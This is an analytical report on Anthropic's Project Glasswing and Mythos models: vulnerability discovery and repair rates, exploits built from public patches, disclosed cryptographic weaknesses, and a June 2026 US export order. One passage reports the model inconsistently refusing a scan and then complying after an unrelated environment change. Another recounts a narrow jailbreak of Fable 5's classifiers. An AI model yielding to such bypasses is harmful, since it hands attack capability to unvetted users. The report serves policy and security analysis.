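Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

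The partners were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the partners to use the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of them. Its account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), notes that the partners' version lacked the extra safeguards on Anthropic's public models. The model still refused some requests, but not consistently. In one case it declined to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the computer it was running on. Anthropic therefore relied on its choice of users to prevent misuse.

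Anthropic had found that people needed little skill to build an attack with Mythos Preview. Some of its engineers, who had no security training, asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. Anthropic also asked the model to turn Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed into attacks. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

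In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. The company expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted the most important software repaired first. It released a successor, Mythos 5, in June, but the government's export order soon suspended it.

### What the partners found

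After about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release.

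Outsiders can check part of this against CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded there by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending much more looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, and might have found many of the same ones with an older model. Cloudflare found a fair number of the same flaws with other models, but those models tended to stop after describing a flaw, while Mythos Preview went on to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack and show that it worked.

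Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that it was uncertain whether it was better at finding them. Its better demonstrations of flaws still saved work, because engineers can decide more quickly whether a flaw is real when they have a working demonstration.

The partners' own repairs are harder to count. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, the blog of *Applied Cryptography* author Bruce Schneier, welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. Anthropic had already partly answered this criticism by pointing out that publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the project from judging most of the results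 while the head start lasts.

### How many flaws were repaired

The best public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It publishes running totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic can safely publish a flaw's details, the entry shows only a hash, a string of characters computed from those details. The hash lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about the flaw when it posted the entry, without revealing the flaw in the meantime.

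The table combines figures from Anthropic (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company VulnCheck. All of the flaws are in open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
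| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the last row to argue that the project was failing, because Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in two months but only 15 repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of the November figures: 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked fixed, 193 it had not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 it had withdrawn.

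Those figures are accurate, but the ledger undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. By that count, maintainers repaired 208 more flaws between VulnCheck's two analyses, not 15. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertised its products at the end of its article.

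Even the higher count, 629 repairs, covers only about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. More than half of the reports had appeared in the ledger since early September, so many maintainers were still within the industry's customary 90 days for a repair. But even if all 629 repairs had been for older reports, they would have covered only about a quarter of them.

VulnCheck also saw the duplicates as a sign that Anthropic was withholding flaws until other people found them. That had happened in some cases, as Garrity (2026) showed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by counting 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that many of the duplicates repeated its own findings, so the number of duplicates doesn't show how often outsiders found a flaw first.

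### Why repairs took so long

Finding software flaws had become cheap. Anthropic ran its search on the operating system OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and found several dozen flaws besides the 27-year-old one it made famous. But before a flaw is eliminated, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a repair already exists and tell the maintainer. The maintainer then has to write, test and release a repair, and every user has to install it.

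Anthropic hired six security firms to check the possible flaws, but said human review was still the rate-limiting step. By November the firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 6,009 of them real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but the company acknowledged that many were real flaws it had lacked the capacity to report. The maintainers of that software could not use the head start because nobody had told them about the flaws.

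Anthropic had also sent thousands of unchecked reports directly to maintainers, many of whom had asked for every report. In October it introduced a scanner that open-source maintainers could ask it to run on their projects. This delivered reports faster but left the maintainers to check them.

Their experience varied widely. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for transferring data that many programs include. He received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had judged 19 not to be security flaws and six to be minor, and was still assessing nine. Programmers had already searched curl thoroughly with other AI tools, so new flaws were unusually hard to find.

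pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, had the opposite problem. He maintains radare2, a program for analysing software, as a hobby. At one o'clock one morning he received 372 well-written reports about its code, which runs to more than a million lines, and he found no false alarms among them. His project's policy was to publish and repair any known flaw within 24 hours. Mozilla had needed more than 100 developers and about two months to produce its 271 repairs.

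Reports that exaggerate a flaw's severity make it harder for maintainers to decide what to repair first. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent high or critical. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

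Companies that owned their code fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic says its business customers used a less capable public model, Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of getting a new scanning tool. They could assign their own staff instead of waiting for a volunteer to answer an email. The difference in speed therefore depended more on who was responsible for the code than on which model they used.

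AI can also write repairs, but engineers still have to check them. When Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write repairs, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. A repair passed only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few did. The models often blocked one route to the flaw and missed another, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Results on six difficult flaws can't establish how well the models repair ordinary ones, but they explain why a maintainer would hesitate to accept hundreds of automatic repairs.

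Some teams Cloudflare spoke to were trying to install every patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thought this would lead them to skip testing, which can take a day. It recommended designing systems so that an attacker who gets through one flaw can't reach everything else. This can also help against flaws nobody has found yet, but redesigning a large system can easily take more than five months.

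### When a repair helps the attacker

A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Anyone can compare the old and new code of an open-source program, then attack people who haven't installed the new version. Companies often delay updates because they need to test them first or shut down a system to install them (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). Most attacks already use known flaws of this kind.

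In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn some recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study of the days between Mozilla publishing a fix in its code and sending it to users. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing.

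The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including preparation and earlier tests, so $1,000 is the cost of one more attack by someone who has already done that work. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. They worked in an offline test environment and make no claim about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders overall. Their attacks also relied on a previously unknown flaw, which they reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in its next release.

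Their result means that an early repair is more valuable than a late one. Mozilla released Firefox 150, with its 271 repairs, on 21 April, about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so most users had plenty of time to install the update. A maintainer who published a similar repair in October gave attackers a clue to the flaw that they could follow with a cheap, uncontrolled model. Repairing the flaw was still right, because attackers might have found it without that clue, but users had days instead of months to install the repair.

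Developers can shorten the time between a repair becoming public and users receiving it, even without access to a better model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping each repair private until it is ready to ship and releasing updates more often. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly. A volunteer project that works entirely in public would find it harder to keep repairs private, and many of its users may not update automatically.

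### Attacks since September

As of September 2026, software companies had been publishing fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI-assisted attacks to grow because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

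Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed automated hacking tools that attackers combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Companies had originally built such tools to test their own security.

The rise began just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, as supporters of delay would have predicted. But the NCSC did not attribute the rise to any one model, and attackers could have used resold access to a hosted model instead of an open one. The NCSC also said that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and had gained no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before.

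Project Glasswing could do little about such attacks because its partners were looking mainly for unknown flaws in widely used software. Many victims would have been safer if they had installed old updates or corrected weak settings, neither of which required Mythos Preview. The head start also gave them time to do this, but the programme did nothing to make them do it.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. But private reporting is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers use them, so the low number could also mean that it worked. It is impossible to tell how much harm the repairs prevented without knowing how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

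### The December cryptography findings

The weaknesses in deployed cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Everyone who uses an affected method therefore has to replace it instead of patching a few lines of code, and two computers can use the new method only if both support it.

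Governments and companies have spent years preparing to adopt post-quantum cryptography, a replacement they designed to resist future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the two companies said the new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move the most critical systems sooner.

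The US government had already begun to warn people. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move. The NSA and two other agencies also said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not say which algorithms it affected.

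#### Why a third discovery is likely

A single discovery might have come from luck or an unusually gifted team. When two laboratories succeed independently within months of each other, they probably shared something that others will soon have, such as a sufficiently capable model.

A simple calculation shows how much the second discovery adds. Suppose that every laboratory with a good enough model has the same unknown chance of finding such a weakness, and that at the start every value of that chance, from zero to one, seems equally likely. If n laboratories look and s of them succeed, the probability that the next one succeeds is

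(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives the next laboratory a 75 per cent chance of success if only Anthropic and OpenAI looked, since both succeeded. If six laboratories looked and the other four found nothing, the chance is 37.5 per cent. With three more laboratories searching, the probability that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent in the first case and about 71 per cent in the second.

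The public does not know how many laboratories looked for a weakness, and few may have a model as good as the two unreleased ones. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, a third team has more than one to find. In either case, their remark that "American labs are not the only research labs" suggests they expect labs in other countries to find one too.

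Ordinary software flaws provide some support for this. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that the company AISLE found and repaired well before Anthropic reported it. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has seen it.

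The timing of a third discovery is much less certain. Open-weight models have recently matched released closed models after three to seven months, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept their discovery dates secret, so outsiders do not know when the head start began. If the same lag applied, others could make similar discoveries during 2027, when many slower organisations would still be replacing their encryption.

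#### What the announcement gave away

The companies withheld their methods, but a rival now knows that a weakness exists, that AI helped to find it, and that the mistake is in the mathematics rather than in someone's program. A research director who might have stopped funding a search for it after a month without results now has a reason to continue for a year.

Other statements narrowed the search for the weakness. The companies ruled out the post-quantum standards. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as saying that organisations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method, could be at risk. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that secure websites. Neither statement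 identifies the weakness. Prince may have been speaking cautiously, and the NSA had not approved the listed methods for government use anyway. But only a few public-key methods are widely used, so even a vague warning leaves a rival with few places to look. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws reveals much less, because a hash could refer to any of thousands of programs.

Complete silence would have protected the method for longer, but it would have given organisations no reason to move faster than the several years they had planned. GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography secret because it did not need anyone else to act. Anthropic and OpenAI had to disclose enough to convince almost everyone who runs a secure website to act. The NCSC's confirmation helped because the NCSC does not sell AI models.

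Even switching promptly to a safer method can't protect everything. If the weakness lets an attacker recover keys, someone who recorded encrypted messages before the switch could still read them later. For messages that must stay secret for many years, defenders may already have lost the useful part of their head start.

### The case against choosing the defenders

Selective access leaves out defenders the developer did not choose. SecurityPal (2026) contrasts the large companies that repaired their own code quickly with the volunteer projects where repairs stalled. The chosen companies' customers also benefited, but an organisation that runs its own software, such as a hospital with a custom records system, needed someone to search that software for flaws, because none of Microsoft's repairs would have helped with it.

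Anthropic reduced this problem by adding partners and by letting security professionals apply to use its public models with fewer restrictions. But maintainers could not request its open-source scanner until October, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3. Projects that Anthropic had not already scanned therefore got this help only after the head start had ended.

Giving everyone access would have ended the head start immediately. A larger group also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe. Anthropic had reason to begin with companies such as Apple and Microsoft, because fixing their software protects many people. This argument is weaker for the security companies on the list. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model to fix their products, but they also learned how such models attack months before their smaller rivals did.

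A developer gains power by choosing its partners. Anthropic could decide which companies got an advantage while hoping to sell services to many of them. It also decided which results to publish, and companies that want to stay in the programme have a reason to avoid criticising Anthropic. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose partners for commercial reasons, but an excluded company has no independent body to appeal to.

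The cryptography findings gave governments this kind of power too. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Cloudflare received a briefing, while most organisations learned only that they should hurry. The NCSC heard from its American partner through classified channels that were unavailable to countries without such a relationship.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. It can benefit from a weakness until its targets replace the affected method. There is no public evidence that it has used this one, and it has urged operators of sensitive American systems to move quickly. Still, it knew about differential cryptanalysis for years while designers elsewhere built ciphers vulnerable to it. A foreign company now deciding how urgently to replace its encryption has to rely partly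 on an agency that might prefer a delay.

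## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. It used the Export Administration Regulations, which it had applied to commercial encryption since 1996. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The order is therefore the closest modern test of the 1990s approach, although it lasted only 18 days.

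### From release to shutdown and back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
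| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use and relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. Anthropic had set them to refuse many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The US government had helped test these safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military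 intelligence* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. It required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide" and for transfers to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered a bank in Paris, a foreign student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

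Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain how. Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that this letter did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen the first users of Mythos 5 on its own, but now the government had to approve the list.

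Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Two accounts of the finding

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power.

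David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the safeguards. He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by any definition, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one.

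Sacks was relaying what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Other reporting supports part of his account. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials told Amodei the NSA had verified the bypass. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites Politico for the claim that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But according to press reports retold in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, he asked for more time and information without committing either way. Officials could have taken that as a refusal even if Amodei thought the discussion was still open.

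In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour, and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, for Fable 5. It described the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed as minor and already known. It also argued that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the government's standard would stop almost every new release if officials applied it to the whole industry.

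By 30 June Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models. It reported that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including Haiku 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model. Kimi K2.7 was the most important comparison because anyone abroad could run it without American permission.

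Anthropic was making the same foreign-availability argument that software companies had made in the 1990s, and like them it was losing business to the controls. Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It also reported that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that finding does not confirm Anthropic's results for the other models.

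Even if the comparison is accurate, it covers only what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so Kimi K2.7 could not do everything that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Officials could reasonably worry that the method used to get past the safeguards might be extended. Anthropic replied that the method had got the model to do only routine defensive work. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders judge who is right.

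In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for that assessment.

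*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards that officials could have been using. The first asks how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get, and the second restricts any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison is central under the first standard but almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer's best argument for the second is that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument applies more to published weights than to Fable 5, which Anthropic could still switch off.

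Hoefer also suspects that officials will gradually shift to the second standard because it is easier to apply. To use the first, they would have to track what every leading foreign model can do. Under the encryption rules, officials had avoided similar work because they could check a product's key length without finding out what foreigners sold.

#### Other possible motives

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round. Officials may have included Mythos because they distrusted some of the people who already had it. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report, based on one unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Semafor later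 reported that officials thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Others suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), but the ruling did not concern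 the export order.

The 1990s rules at least applied to every company that sold encryption. When an order is addressed to one company, it is harder to tell whether the government is judging the technology or the company.

### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never issued one this broad. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence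 applications.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One covers exports to military-intelligence users from a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd basis for an order that also excluded the citizens of every American ally. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

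Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned both choices in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence use, and whether it had met the 2018 law's public notice and consultation requirements for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

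Even if both provisions applied, Commerce still had to show that using a model involves an export. The deemed-export rule applies to foreigners inside the United States, but only when someone releases controlled technology or source code to them. Rozenshtein considers whether Anthropic might have been exporting the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law because they are the technology itself. But they stayed on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

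A model's answers could also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user that information, Anthropic would clearly have released it. But in his letter, Lutnick named the models without specifying which answers or controlled items worried him. Rozenshtein argues that to block every answer because a few might be dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

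Treating access alone as a release is harder to justify. A customer sends a question over the internet and receives a reply without seeing the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered such use.

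Commerce could answer that a foreign developer can use access to distil the model. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export. This reading of the rules is persuasive, but distillation is a more practical threat than the comparison suggests. Anthropic had also weakened its own position by accusing Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale.

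The State Department made a related argument in the 1990s when it restricted the export of Phil Karn's floppy disk because of what the code on it could do. But a foreign owner could have kept that disk, whereas Anthropic can end a foreign customer's access to its model by closing the account. The customer would still have the answers the model had already given.

#### The exception for published software

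The regulations do not cover software that its owner has made widely available to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review, this exception gave Anthropic a plausible defence and is linked to the First Amendment, on which Daniel Bernstein relied when he challenged the encryption rules. However, the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy. Anthropic would have had trouble arguing both that it had published the model and that it had never released the technology to its customers. A developer that posts its weights has a much stronger claim to the exception.

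Commerce had few better options. It could not use a control-list entry for model weights because in 2025 the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule that created one. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, The Next Web (2026) reports. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 counted as informational material. Anthropic did not join the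 suit.

Legion would have faced a difficult case. The 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, so Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as Karn had found.

The court never ruled on these questions because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Bernstein and Karn also lost their chance of a final judgment when the government changed its rules, but their cases took years, while Legion's ended in less than six weeks.

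### What the order could and could not do

Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving the letter. Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP even the day after its release, because people in other countries already had copies. The shutdown is strong evidence that a government can quickly stop people from using a particular hosted model if its developer cooperates.

The order could not exclude foreigners without also excluding Americans. Netscape had sold a separate browser for Americans, but Anthropic had no domestic edition of Fable 5, which it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that some customers reach such models through other companies' products, so the developer may not know who the final user is. To enforce a ban by nationality, Anthropic and those companies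 would have had to check every user's citizenship or residence.

Fable 5 had its full abilities built in and relied on a check to limit them, like the international browsers that used 128-bit encryption only with approved banks. Users could remove the browser's check with Fortify, but Anthropic's check ran on the company's own servers, so users could only look for requests that got past it. Anthropic could also improve the check for everyone at once, and by 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time.

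That repair made Fable 5 less useful to honest customers, because the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Those requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

The order did not cover rival models. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, anyone who wanted the help described in the Amazon report could still get it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without a comparable public dispute. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, and Spencer Fane writes that it did so after a government request. Officials had no similar influence over Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

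The 18 days gave defenders no useful head start. The order took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find flaws, and the American institutions on Lutnick's list had to wait two weeks for it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The 18 days would have been more useful to defenders if the government had let them keep Mythos 5 while Anthropic repaired Fable 5. Lutnick's 26 June letter allowed something close to this, but only for American institutions.

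European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. In the 1990s, a similar dependence helped Brokat sell German encryption software to European banks. The order ended too soon to show whether foreign customers would switch suppliers, or how quickly a rival could have reproduced Fable 5 while it was unavailable.

### The settlement

Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic when he withdrew the controls. DW reports that the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government has not published the detailed terms. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

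Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research. Some of this was not new, since the company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Anthropic did not accept that the Amazon finding justified the order.

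Anthropic also began drafting an industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposal, assessors would consider:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people can find it.

The first test would make foreign availability part of the assessment, because a jailbreak would score low if widely available models could already do what it enables. But officials would not have to follow the scale, and the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

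The settlement created no standing procedure. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also does not cover other developers. Before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated its call for such a law, applied equally to all leading developers.

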